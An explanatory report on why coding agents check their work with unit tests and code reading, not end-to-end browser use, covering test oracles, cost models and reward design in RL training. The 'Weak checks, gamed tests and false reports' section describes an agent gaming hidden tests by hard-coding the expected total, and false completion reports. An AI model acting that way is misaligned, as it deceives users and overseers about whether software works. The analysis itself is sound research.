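# Why coding agents check their work with tests and code reading instead of using the result as a user would

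## The levels at which software can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and uses other tools in a loop to complete a software task. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. A person describes a feature or a fault, and the agent changes the code and returns the result. Before returning it, the agent usually checks its work, whether by rereading the code, running small tests, sending a request to a server, or opening the program and using it as a customer would. Agents often stop after a check close to the code, such as rereading it or running small tests, but a feature can pass such a check and still fail for the person who asked for it. Proposed explanations concern the effort each check takes, the tools the agent has, and the behavior rewarded in its training.

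### How a run ends

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside OpenAI's command-line agent. The software around the model combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool request, such as a terminal command, or a message for the user. If it returns a tool request, the software carries it out, appends the output to the text and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, and the run ends when the model returns a message.

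Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and contains the rule that ends a run. The completion report is the agent's final message, in which it states what it did and whether the result works.

*Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic's Claude Code team, gives the stop criterion for an ordinary request as Claude's own judgement that the task is complete or that it needs more context, so a run can end without the feature working. In the guide's example, a user asks for a like button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the button over for the user to check by hand, so the user is the first person to press it.

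A harness can also leave the choice of check open. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides a run into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the model deciding what each step requires. Zhu and Cai (2026) set a stricter standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents. They write that verification must compare the observed state of the world with the objective, and that asking the same model whether it succeeded is not enough. Their standard still does not specify where to observe that state.

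### A coupon field that does nothing

Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an agent to add a coupon field to the checkout page. The code SAVE10 should take 10 per cent off. The agent writes code for the page, which runs in the customer's browser, and code for the server, which computes the total. When the customer presses "Apply", the page sends the coupon in a field named `couponCode`. The server code reads a field named `coupon`, which is missing, so it treats the order as having no coupon and returns the full price with a success status. A customer with a £50 basket who applies SAVE10 still sees £50 instead of £45, and no error appears anywhere.

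The coupon example is invented, but this type of fault is familiar. *TeleGen* (2026) presents a method for improving generated web applications with records of how they run. Its repair prompt includes an instruction to make the page's calls match the server's "routes, methods, and payloads". In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build AI agents for business tasks and found a fault similar to the coupon one. In their harness, one model wrote instructions for a second model that did the coding, and the exact names of input and output fields were lost in about 10% of builds. The strongest models did not have this problem.

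### Stimulus, observation, oracle

Testing a program means doing something to it and observing the response. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, bases its definitions on these two parts, the stimulus and the observation. In the shop, the stimulus is typing SAVE10 and pressing the button, and the observation is the total on the page. The oracle is whatever then decides whether £50 is the right total.

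The survey defines an oracle *D* as a partial function from sequences of stimuli and observations to true or false, meaning that *D* has no value for some sequences. It compares *D* with the ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*, so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*, so that it accepts everything correct. Real oracles cannot in general be both, and most cover only some of the required behaviour. A test suite is the standard example, because it checks only a sample of behaviours.

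For example, a test might give the server's discount function a price of 50 and the code SAVE10, and check that it returns 45. If the function returns 45, the test correctly passes. But the test doesn't cover the customer's sequence of typing the code, pressing the button and reading the total, and *D* has no value for that sequence. The agent makes a mistake when it then treats a pass on the function as a pass on the checkout.

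Barr and colleagues also describe implicit oracles, which rely on general knowledge such as "a crash is nearly always a fault" and don't depend on what the program is for. They don't help with the coupon, because nothing crashes. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge the outcome. The shop owner can do that at a glance. The agent can too, because the 10 per cent is in the request, but only if it looks at the total.

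### From the source code to the live shop

The level of checking is the point at which a check observes the software. A lower-level check is one made closer to the code than the point where the user meets the software. For the coupon field the levels look like this:

| Level | Check | What the agent observes | Does the fault show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Read the page and server files | Two different field names | Only if the agent compares them |
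| Build | Compile and type-check both parts | No errors | Not unless both parts share one definition of the request |
| Single function | Run unit tests, with a mock server for the page | All tests pass | No |
| API | Send a request to the server with curl | A total of £45 | Not if the agent uses the server's field name |
| Interface | Type SAVE10 in a browser and press the button | The total stays at £50 | Yes |
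| Deployed product | Do the same in the live shop | The total stays at £50 | Yes |

Reading the code applies no stimulus, so it is not a test in the survey's terms. An agent can still find this fault by reading if it compares the page's request with the code that receives it. The repair prompt in *TeleGen* relies on that kind of inspection and forbids the agent to run sandbox tests. But the prompt also lists tasks, their expected results, and which ones failed. An agent that has just written both files has no such list to direct its reading.

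A type checker verifies that the parts of a program fit together, for example that a function written for numbers never receives text. But the page and the server are separate programs that exchange the request as plain data, so both can compile even if the page uses the wrong field name. If a developer makes both import a shared definition of the request, that mistake can become a build error. What a low-level check can catch therefore depends partly on the software's design.

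A unit test is a small program that calls one piece of code and compares its output with an expected value. The server's discount function takes a price and a code as arguments, so its test doesn't involve the field name. The page's code needs a response from a server, so the agent tests it with a mock, a stand-in for a real component. The mock accepts `couponCode`, because that is what the page sends, and returns £45. The page displays £45 and the test passes. Hora and Robbes (2026) write in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that a test with mocks gives assurance only if the mocks match the real implementations, and this mock doesn't match the real server. In *Larger Testing*, a chapter on practice at Google, Graves traces many mismatches to engineers who mock a component that somebody else wrote and misremember how it behaves. The coupon agent wrote the real server itself,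 perhaps minutes earlier, but the test still misses the mismatch because it never runs the page with that server.

Mocks are common in agents' tests. Hora and Robbes examined more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) from 2025, in 2,168 repositories, and found that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. They counted a commit as an agent's if the agent was its author or co-author, so people contributed to some of these commits. The figures don't show how often a mock hides a fault. Google's *Test Doubles* accepts that stand-ins are imperfect and recommends supplementing unit tests that use them with larger tests that run the real implementation.

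Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when one agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, and the user has to check whether they capture the intent as well as reading the code. AppSci-Bench gives some idea of the size of the problem, though for evaluations of AI systems rather than unit tests. The models wrote their own evaluations while building, and 86 of 132 builds reached a near-perfect score on them, while scores on the benchmark's held-out tasks stayed much lower. For one model, Claude Opus 4.8, Srivastava and colleagues found that the self-assigned score rose by an average of 16.9 points per build and the held-out score by 3.2. When both scores moved, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11, so the model's own evaluations were useful for telling whether a build was improving but greatly overstated how much.

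One level up, the agent starts the real server and sends it a request with curl, a command-line program that transmits a request and prints the reply. This check involves no mock, but the agent has to write the request, and the obvious place to find the field name is the server's code. It sends `coupon` and receives £45, which confirms only that the server handles a request the page never sends. Copying the page's actual request into curl would expose the fault. A correct-looking reply can also be fake. In an analysis of generated web applications, *FullStack-Agent* (2026) attributes 34.3% of backend errors to servers that returned a plausible fake response without accessing the database. A shop with that fault could return £45 without saving the order.

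An end-to-end check in the browser, where customers use the shop, runs the whole system and observes the outcome. This is the lowest level in the table at which an ordinary attempt to use the coupon reveals the fault, but only with the right stimulus and the right oracle. If the agent opens the page, takes a screenshot of the new field and stops, it learns only that the field exists. If it presses the button but looks only for error messages, which is an implicit oracle, it will find nothing wrong. To find the fault, it has to press the button and check whether the total changes. The sample instructions in Anthropic's guide describe roughly this check, in which the agent clicks the new control, confirms the expected change, and takes screenshots before and after.

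Some engineers would not put the main test in the browser. Graves calls interface tests "notoriously unreliable and costly" and says it is often easier to test the boundary between page and server separately, then run the larger tests through the server's public API. That is sensible advice for a large company's test suite. It would also protect the shop if someone wrote the boundary test, because the coupon fault is at that boundary.

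Even if the agent finds the mistake, changes the page to send `coupon`, and sees £45 in a browser on the developer's machine, the live shop can still fail. Its database may not contain SAVE10, for example. Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages, and unit tests alone cannot verify that a program works with its live configuration. Google's *Continuous Integration* also describes version skew, in which incompatible versions of code or data run side by side. A customer whose browser still has yesterday's page will keep sending the old field name. Only a check on the deployed product covers these cases, and it risks disturbing real customers.

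### Who uses the artifact

The user-facing effect of software is whatever the person or program using it observes, so checking it doesn't always require a browser. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) matches the check to the interface through which someone uses the software, so a page needs a browser, an API needs requests, and a command-line tool needs someone to run it. A library, a package of code for other programmers to build on, needs a program that uses it, because a component such as a data table shows its behaviour only when an application displays and uses it. In the paper's controlled experiment, no agent chose a suitable check unprompted.

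The level of check that comes closest to real use depends on who the customer is. If the shop owner sells the discount service to other shops as an API, a curl request with the documented field name is an end-to-end check, and the browser page matters little. If the agent's task was to write a small library for computing discounts, a test that calls its public function comes very close to what the library's user will do. A unit test is weak in the web shop because customers there use the browser page and don't call the function directly.

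In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, Willison (2025) says that anyone submitting a change should first see the code do the right thing and include an automated test that fails if someone undoes the change. The automated test guards against later breakage, but Willison reports that he has regretted almost every occasion on which he relied on it instead of trying the program. He finds that agents need very little encouragement to write automated tests, but he teaches or prompts them to run command-line tools and to take screenshots after styling changes. He adds that manual and automated tests are effectively the same thing for an agent, since software carries out both. They still differ in the level at which they check the program.

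### Weak checks, gamed tests and false reports

An agent that hands over the broken coupon field may have done one of several different things. In the simplest case, it ran its unit tests, they passed, and it stopped. The tests were genuine and the agent reported them accurately, but they could not reveal the fault. Weak checks of this kind are the main subject here.

Gaming a test is a separate problem from the level at which the test runs. Suppose the owner grades the work with hidden tests, whose source code the agent cannot see. One of them submits the discount code SAVE10 with a £50 basket and requires a total of £45. The agent works out the expected figure from the name of the failing test and writes server code that returns 45 whenever the discount code is SAVE10. The test passes, but a customer with an £80 basket also pays £45. Researchers call this reward hacking when the tests also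 determine the outcome reward, a training signal computed from the final result of a run. Running the same test through the browser would not prevent this, because it would still check only a £50 basket.

A weak check is not always easy to distinguish from a gamed test. Ma and colleagues distinguish the failure they observed from reward hacking because a correct program would have passed every test and the agents could not read the test code. But they leave open whether the agents knowingly pursued a stand-in for the real goal, which would be a failure of integrity, or did not recognise it as a stand-in, which would be a failure of competence.

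A false report is a fault in the agent's completion report, not in its check. If the agent writes that it opened the checkout page and saw the discount, a reader can compare this with the trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, actions and the results it saw. If the trajectory contains no browser action, the statement is false whether or not the coupon field works. The sentence "The coupon field now works" is harder to classify when the agent has run only unit tests. It doesn't invent a check, but it claims that a feature works for users based on evidence about single functions. If the agent had written that the unit tests pass and that it has not tried the page, the check would have been just as weak, but the owner would have known to type in a coupon before opening the shop.

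## Why a check close to the code costs an agent less

The agent that stopped after its unit tests could have started the shop, typed SAVE10 and pressed "Apply". It may have stopped there because the unit tests take one command and a few seconds, while the browser check needs a running server, a browser, a coupon in the database and many more steps. If the agent loses little by missing a fault, the easier check can be the better choice even though it reveals less.

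### What a check is worth

A simple rule makes the bargain precise. The expected value of a check *k* is

*q* · *s*ₖ · *L* − *c*ₖ

Here *q* is the chance that the work contains a fault, *s*ₖ is the chance that the check reveals the fault if there is one, *L* is the loss from missing it, and *c*ₖ is the cost of the check. The first part is the loss the check prevents on average, assuming the agent repairs any fault it finds.

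In an invented example, the work has a fault with probability 0.3, and catching it saves *L* dollars. A unit test costs $0.01 and reveals the fault 40% of the time, so it is worth 0.12*L* − 0.01. A browser check costs $0.50 and reveals the fault 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.24*L* − 0.50. The browser check is worth more only when *L* exceeds about $4.08.

| Loss from a missed fault | Value of the unit test | Value of the browser check |
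|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.11 | −$0.26 |
| $3 | $0.35 | $0.22 |
| $10 | $1.19 | $1.90 |
| $200 | $23.99 | $47.50 |

The agent can also run the unit test first and then decide whether to open the browser. Without the unit test, the browser check is worth its cost once *L* exceeds about $2.10. If the unit test passes, the chance of a remaining fault drops from 30% to about 20%. The browser check is then worth its cost only if *L* exceeds about $3.70, assuming it would reveal every fault the unit test would. A pass therefore weakens the case for checking further, but it should do so only if the unit test could have revealed the fault. In the coupon example it could not, because the mock accepted the wrong field name. For that fault *s*ₖ is zero, so the unit test has a net value of minus one cent however large the loss.

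*L* is the agent's loss from a missed fault, which can differ from the user's. A broken coupon field might cost the shop owner $200 in abandoned orders, and if *L* were also $200, the browser check would clearly be the better choice. But a missed fault affects the agent's choice only if its instructions or, more likely, its training made such faults count against a run. If hidden tests call only the server's discount function, *L* is zero for a broken page, and the browser check is worth minus 50 cents.

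The agent doesn't pay for computing either. The cost affects it through limits on time, steps and text, and perhaps through a learned preference for short runs. The customer does pay, and a missed fault costs the customer money even before anyone loses an order. Replit, which sells an agent that builds web applications, charges for browser testing by effort, and says in its documentation that testing often saves money by avoiding later repair sessions. Replit sells both the testing and the repairs, but its claim fits the rule because the price of the next session is part of the customer's *L*.

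### Whether agents weigh the cost

The rule describes a sensible choice, but agents may not make the calculation. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, that had to write code to read a data file without knowing its format, such as which character separates the columns. The model could look up one feature of the format, or run its code and see what happened. Each action multiplied the final reward by a stated discount factor. When running code reduced the reward less than a lookup did, it was often worth guessing the format from the file's name and running the code straight away.

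The model always looked something up before running any code, whatever the relative penalties for the two actions, both when the researchers only prompted it and after they had trained it on the discounted reward. When they supplied estimated probabilities for each format, it began to adapt to the penalties. The difference was sharper in a puzzle about finding a prize in one of three boxes, where the model followed the best strategy in 23% of cases without the probabilities and 94% with them. It could therefore apply a rule of this kind when given the equivalent of *q*, but otherwise followed a fixed habit. These are toy tasks and a small model, and in the file task the habit was to check too much. Still, the results are a reason to think that agents learn habits shaped by the resources a check uses, rather than weighing those resources during each run.

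An agent can also misjudge how much work a check takes. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes an agent that advised against end-to-end tests because setting them up would be overkill for the project. The author expected the set-up to take three hours by hand. When told to do it anyway, the agent finished in three minutes. The author thinks the agent had estimated the work as if a person would do it.

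### Obstacles between the agent and the page

Some agents have only a file editor and a terminal, so they either can't check the interface or must install a browser first. Giving them a browser removes that obstacle, but several others remain, and models sometimes don't use the browser.

To check the shop in a browser, the agent needs the database, the server and the page running together. It must install what they depend on, start them and wait until they respond. By contrast, *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, defines a small test as one that runs in a single process and uses neither the network nor the disk. Benchmarks can leave out the work of starting an application. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models looked for bugs in 102 AI-generated web applications,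 but the framework launched each application before the model began.

The agent may also have to log in. It needs a test account to do so, and CAPTCHAs and two-factor codes exist to keep programs out. The practitioner's agent stopped at such prompts and asked for help. Saving the logged-in state partly solves this, because a person may then need to log in only once. Playwright is a widely used tool for controlling browsers, and its documentation, *Coding agents*, lists commands for saving and reloading that state.

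The right data must also exist. The coupon check needs SAVE10 in the database and a basket worth £50, and some faults appear only under much more specific conditions. *RippleGUItester* (2026) describes a system in which models test changes to desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. In Firefox, one change left the form for a new login open after the user pressed "Save", but only if the list of logins was sorted by username. The system missed the fault because it tested sorting and creating a login separately, but never together. In the game engine Godot, many faults appear only inside a small sample game, and the system often ran out of steps while building one.

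An agent using a browser can place orders, send messages and delete records, so someone has to decide what it is allowed to do. The practitioner approved browser operations in advance to avoid a prompt every few clicks, but still specifies the environment, the data and the permitted actions for each check. In one session the browser tool blocked most of the sites until each was approved, and an agent that runs overnight has nobody to approve them.

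If the agent works from screenshots, the model must work out facts from a picture, such as where the button is, what the total is and whether the page has finished loading. Mistakes in this step lead to false alarms. Of the 319 faults that *RippleGUItester* reported, 171 were false alarms, and 78 of those came from shifting layouts or from screenshots taken before the screen had stopped changing. False alarms add to *c*ₖ because the agent has to investigate them and may try to fix code that already worked.

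The agent also has to connect the code with the page. It wrote the button as a line in a file and now has to find it on the screen, where two buttons may have the same label. Tracing a fault from the page back to the code is harder. A failing unit test usually identifies the function, the expected value and the actual value, but when a total on the page wrongly stays at £50, the fault could be in the page, the request, the server or the database. Bender gives the difficulty of debugging as one reason for Google's move from system-wide tests to smaller ones.

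Finally, browser output fills the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *CLIs are more token-efficient than MCP. Or are they?*, by the website monitoring company Checkly, describes how severe this problem was in 2025. Connecting Playwright's tools to an agent used 5,900 tokens before the user had typed anything, and every click or keystroke returned a text outline of the entire page. Playwright now saves the outlines to disk and the agent reads one only when it needs it, so the problem is much smaller than it was a year ago.

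### What the checks have cost in practice

Replit estimated that testing a five-field form through the screen cost about $0.50 and took 30 to 90 seconds with a 2025 model. Larger jobs cost far more, even with newer models. *RippleGUItester*, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged $5.99 and 54.8 minutes for each proposed code change. It ran at most seven scenarios per change, so each scenario cost at least about $0.86 on average, which covered running it on the program both before and after the change. Deciding what to test cost only $0.26. The rest was spent on operating the program and judging the results, which was expensive mainly because of the high-resolution screenshots.

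Checkly measured a task closer to the coupon check. An agent searched a demonstration shop, put a product in the cart and confirmed that the cart showed the correct amount. The sessions ended with 45,000 to 50,000 tokens in the context window. Morph's *Playwright MCP (2026)* (2026), a vendor's page, gives a much higher figure of about 114,000 tokens, or $0.34 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a typical browser task through Playwright's standard agent tools, and 27,000 through its command-line version. It credits both counts to the Playwright team. Checkly found almost no difference between the standard tools and the command-line version, and considers such comparisons out of date.

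Token use varies similarly on other interfaces. *LLM-Guided Scenario-based GUI Testing* (2025) reports 17,186 to 84,113 tokens per scenario for tasks such as setting an alarm or writing a note in an app. Token use also depends heavily on the model that performs the check. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (2026) covers programs that draw their menus and forms as text. A ten-minute run used about 24,000 tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 150,000 with Claude Opus 4.8. Over the whole study, DeepSeek found 16 distinct faults and Claude found 24.

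Unit tests cost money too. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), Claude Code succeeded on 70.6% of test-writing tasks with a budget of $3 per task, but on only 44.2% for $1 or less. So for about a quarter of the tasks, successful test-writing cost more than $1, which is twice Replit's estimate for the form. The one cent in the worked example is a fair price for running a small existing test, but much too low for writing good tests in an unfamiliar project. The two kinds of check do differ in cost, but often by less than the example suggests.

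### Why terminal output suits a language model

A shell, the program behind a terminal window, takes typed commands and returns text. If a test fails, the harness can add a line such as "expected 45, got 50" directly to the model's input, usually with the name of the file. The model can act on this text without a screenshot or screen coordinates. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes how agents write temporary tests partly to see what a program does, by running it and printing values. The study's standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether, when and how to test, which favors the more convenient form of feedback.

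But *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) points out that terminal and compiler output alone doesn't capture how a page looks or responds in the browser. An agent can partly get around this by writing a short script that opens the page, types SAVE10, presses the button and prints the total as text. Hong and colleagues compared this method with two others, using Claude Opus 4.7. The model found on average 42.6% of the known bugs in an application when it used scripts, and 32.9%, at a higher cost, when it used screen positions, mouse and keyboard. They argue that writing code is a more native way for language models to act than imitating a person's clicks.

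In the same study, Claude Code found 35.9% of the known bugs by reading the source code, without running anything. If this share and the one for scripted browser testing replace the invented values of *s*ₖ, with the other numbers unchanged, scripted browser testing beats code reading only when *L* exceeds about $24. However, only about 11% of the bugs reported from code reading matched a known one, compared with 38% for the scripts, so code reading leaves the agent with many false leads. The task was also an open-ended search for subtle bugs across a whole application. An agent that has just added a coupon field knows which button to press and what total to expect, so its chance of revealing a fault in that field should be much higher.

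Coding agents probably favour tests partly because they imitate their training data, as well as for convenience. Language models learn to program largely from public code, which includes many unit tests because developers store them next to the code they test. A developer who opens a page, tries a button and is satisfied usually leaves no file behind. The training data therefore contains many examples of a change accompanied by unit tests and few of a change accompanied by a look at the page. This is an inference from what code repositories contain, and it doesn't establish how much of the behaviour comes from imitation rather than later training.

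### The test pyramid

Human engineers also favour small tests. The test pyramid, which Mike Cohn made popular in a 2009 book, has many unit tests at its base and a few tests that go through the user interface at its tip. *Test Pyramid* (2012), an article on Martin Fowler's website, explains that interface tests run slowly, take a lot of work to write and are liable to break whenever someone improves the page. Google's rough target, according to Bender, is 80% unit tests, 15% tests of a few components together and 5% end-to-end tests. Some engineers there skip tests that become slow or unreliable.

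*Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests* (Wacker, 2015), a post on Google's testing blog, is the best-known argument for checking close to the code. Wacker describes a fictionalised team that relies on end-to-end tests and finishes its work a week late. In an unsigned reply in the comments, someone who appears to be Wacker compares a 12-minute end-to-end run with unit tests that take less than a tenth of a second each. In a later reply, someone who is apparently also Wacker asks whether somewhat better quality is worth twice the time. On this view, an agent that runs its unit tests and stops has learned good professional practice.

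That practice still includes some end-to-end checks, though few. Wacker suggests making them 10% of a team's tests. Another of the unsigned replies suggests that a team imagine it may write only ten end-to-end tests and ask where it would put them. Pirocanac (2021), also on Google's blog, would use them for "critical user journeys", the steps users take to reach their most important goals. For a web shop, paying at the checkout is surely one of these. Bender (2016), in Google's series of one-page guides *Testing on the Toilet*, admits that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable but still calls them a critical part of the mix. Even the team in Wacker's post gained something from them. *Ignore Google; Just Say Yes to End-to-End Tests* (2017), a blogger's reply, quotes the post's list of what went well, which includes fixing faults before they reached customers.

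Most of the pyramid's objections to high-level tests apply to tests that a team keeps and reruns. Someone has to repair them when the page changes, and delays and random failures add up as the collection grows. An agent that tries the coupon once before handing it over has none of this upkeep. The practitioner whose agent objected to end-to-end tests makes the same distinction, keeping a permanent set of tests for recurring checks and using a single directed session to explore a particular change. The case for the pyramid also depends on conditions that can change. A footnote in *Test Pyramid* accepts that lower-level tests would be unnecessary if high-level tests were fast, reliable and easy to modify.

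Google's engineers also need more than unit tests to release a product. Their teams often run the large tests separately, while building and releasing the software, so a developer who runs only small tests during the day can count on a later check. A shop owner who receives a coupon field from an agent usually has no such process, so if the agent doesn't try the field, the owner or a customer will be the first to try it.

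## What training rewards teach agents to check

How much an agent is penalised for missing a fault depends largely on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a grader scores the outcome, and training adjusts the model to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can learn to test a checkout page, but only if testing the page improves its score.

### From a grade to a habit

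In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the grader gives each attempt a reward after it ends. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, explains that training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The model's actions in that attempt become more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

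Suppose the agent attempts the coupon field eight times, and hidden tests give 1 to the five attempts that pass and 0 to the three that fail. Subtracting the average of 0.625 gives each passing attempt a score of +0.375 and each failing one −0.625. In the simplest version of this training, that score applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including code, commands and the closing message, so a browser check isn't graded separately. If the agent opened the page during a passing attempt, training strengthens that action along with the rest, even if opening the page contributed nothing.

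Over many groups such luck averages out. Let *p* be the share of attempts that include a browser check, *R*₁ their average reward, and *R*₀ the average reward of the others. The attempts with the check then differ from the group average by

*R*₁ − [*pR*₁ + (1 − *p*)*R*₀] = (1 − *p*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

This is positive only when *R*₁ exceeds *R*₀, so if the attempts are otherwise alike, training strengthens the habit of checking only if checking raises the graded score. The model must also sometimes try the check, because training can't strengthen an action that never occurs.

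### Two policies and two graders

In an invented example, a model could settle into either of two policies, or ways of working. Policy A runs unit tests and stops, while policy B also opens the page in a browser and fixes the problems it finds there. The hidden unit tests don't cover the page, so both policies pass them 70% of the time, but A's result works for users 45% of the time and B's 65%. B takes longer, so a length penalty deducts 0.02 from its reward.

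| | Policy A | Policy B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the hidden unit tests | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Works for users | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| Length penalty | 0 | 0.02 | |
| Average reward, graded by the tests | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Average reward, graded by use | 0.45 | 0.63 | +0.18 |

With a length penalty, a reward based on tests pushes the model towards running unit tests and stopping, while a reward based on use pushes it towards also checking the result in a browser. Without the penalty, the tests would reward both behaviours equally, and the model would keep whatever habit it had before, apart from chance. So if the model learned from public code to write unit tests and stop, browser checks can stay rare even when the reward doesn't punish them.

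The two pressures also differ in strength. Most of the variation between attempts comes from passing or failing, which easily hides a difference of 0.02. With attempts split evenly between the policies, that difference would need about 8,400 attempts to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough threshold for telling an effect from chance. The difference of 0.18 would need only about 120. The preference would switch to B once more than 10% of the reward depended on whether the result works for users.

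Test-based grading can favour browser checks too. If opening the page also revealed faults in the server's arithmetic, B would pass more of the hidden tests, and an increase of more than two percentage points would outweigh the penalty. The penalty is invented, but Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained with a similar one in *WebCoder*, deducting 0.1 from any attempt that used up its allotted time.

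### How public training environments grade code

Little is public about the rewards used to train the best-known commercial agents. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the training of Codex and Claude Code only in general terms, as fine-tuning towards people's preferences combined with reinforcement learning. More detail is available about research systems and models with public weights, but these may not be representative of commercial agents.

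Some of these rewards don't require running the program. *SWE-RL* (2025) describes a grader that scores the model's patch, its proposed code change, from 0 to 1 by how similar its text is to the patch that developers had accepted. Two coupon patches that differ only in whether the page sends `couponCode` or `coupon` would get nearly the same score, although only one works. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better code repair when a language model judged whether two patches meant the same thing than when a program compared their wording. The language model might notice the wrong field name, but it also reads the patch without running it.

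The choice of reward can change what a model learns even when every reward is computed from the code. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), training with rewards from a learned scoring model improved the repairs but introduced more syntax errors, while rewarding matching text reduced the syntax errors without improving the model's reasoning.

Other environments run the code. The survey reports that DeepSWE, an openly released coding agent, was rewarded only for verified task completion, and that Qwen3-Coder trained in 20,000 environments running in parallel. *GLM-5* describes more than 10,000 environments built from real faults and feature requests in thousands of code repositories, covering nine programming languages. Each environment has one set of tests that fails on the original code and should pass after the change, and another that passes before the change and should still pass afterwards, to guard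 against breaking something else.

These tests can call a single function or run a whole program, depending on what each project's developers wrote. But if none of a project's tests press the "Apply" button, an agent can break the button without losing any reward. The GLM-5 team writes that in web pages "bugs often surface only when a user clicks a button". To evaluate finished models on web pages, the team has an agent open each page and use it.

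*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) describes SWE-Playground, which creates its own projects instead of collecting them from public repositories. A language model first proposes a command-line project. Its instructions rule out graphical interfaces so that automated tests can grade everything. They also call for demanding algorithms and exclude basic applications that mainly create, read, update and delete records, which would probably rule out most small web shops.

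The system then divides the project into tasks, each about the size of one ordinary code change, with a checklist of required tests. One agent sets up the files and empty functions. Another, instructed to be as strict as possible, writes the unit tests without considering how a later agent will implement the feature. A coding agent then does the task, and the system restores the original tests before grading so the agent can't pass by editing them.

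The coding agent must first write its own checking scripts from the task description, which gives it practice in testing. Zhu and colleagues later let it read the graders' tests because they are so strict that few solutions would pass otherwise. So far, they have used the environment to record successful work for other models to imitate, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

If an agent can run the exact tests that will grade it, it knows its grade once they pass, and opening the page it built takes extra steps without raising the reward. Visible tests can also lead the agent to write code that passes them but doesn't do what the user asked. If the tests are hidden, the agent's own checks can still reveal a fault that would have lost it the reward. Hidden tests therefore encourage more checking, though mainly of the behaviour the agent expects them to cover.

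### Rewards read from the page

Researchers who train models to build web pages often grade the page itself. The reason given in *ReLook* (2025) is that unit tests and automatic code checkers are "blind to visual defects". But a page can look right and still not work, so it matters whether the grader uses the page or only looks at it. *UI2Code^N* (2025) describes a reward for looking like a target picture. *WebVibe* (2026) and *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) add rewards for what the page does when someone acts on it. *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has a second agent try the site.

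| Work | How the grader scores a page | Would it expose the coupon fault? |
|---|---|---|
| *UI2Code^N* | A vision model compares the page with a target picture | No |
| *ReLook* | A vision model reads the code and views screenshots taken at several moments | Only if it notices the mismatch in the code |
| Dou and colleagues, for pages built from a written description | A program looks for the required content, and a vision model scores a screenshot | No |
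| *WebVibe* | A browser runs checks of links and controls, and a vision model judges the page's appearance | Only if one of the checks covers the coupon |
| *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* | A judge compares pictures from before and after an action | Probably, if the action is pressing "Apply" |
| Lu and colleagues | A vision model scores a screenshot, and an agent tries out the site's functions | Yes, if the agent tries the coupon and checks the total |

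*WebVibe* bases half the reward on the share of link and control checks that pass and half on the page's appearance, and gives nothing to a page that fails to load. The 50% weight on using the page is well above the 10% needed in the invented example. But the model only writes the page's code, and the grader opens the page in a browser, so the model can learn to write pages that pass the checks without learning to check pages itself.

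Lu and colleagues' training also produced better websites, but their results don't show that the models got better at checking their work. After each step that runs without an error, their system takes a screenshot, and a vision model scores it. Once the page looks good enough, an agent tries the site's functions and the system scores the result. The sum of the two scores is the reward for that step. This training raised a small model's accuracy on a website benchmark from 38.9% to 45.4%, and a second model's from 38.6% to 43.4%. But the checks are built into the system, and the training adjusts only the code-writing part of the model's output, so the models had little opportunity to learn when to check.

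Dou and colleagues come closer to measuring how often an agent chooses to look at its result. Their agent decides when to run a command that builds the application, opens it and returns a screenshot. They examined early training on tasks that required copying a page from a picture, where 60% of the reward depended on how closely the result matched the picture. At the start, the agent used the screenshot command in 79.8% of attempts. That share fell to 66.9% while rewards were falling, then rose to 78.7% as rewards recovered.

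This reward didn't increase checking beyond its original level, at least over the 14 training steps analysed. That level was already high, perhaps because copying a picture calls for looking at the result. Screenshots and reward fell and recovered together, which suggests that screenshots helped the agent earn reward, but at the same time the agent also repeated more operations without changing anything and consulted its supplied instructions less often.

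The agent's language was a poor guide to its behaviour. Its use of the word "check" rose from 60 to 85 occurrences per 10,000 words while its use of screenshots fell. In one highly repetitive attempt, the agent kept opening the same picture files, but each time the harness returned a notice that it had left the image out. A count of inspection commands would have included these attempts even though the agent never saw the pictures.

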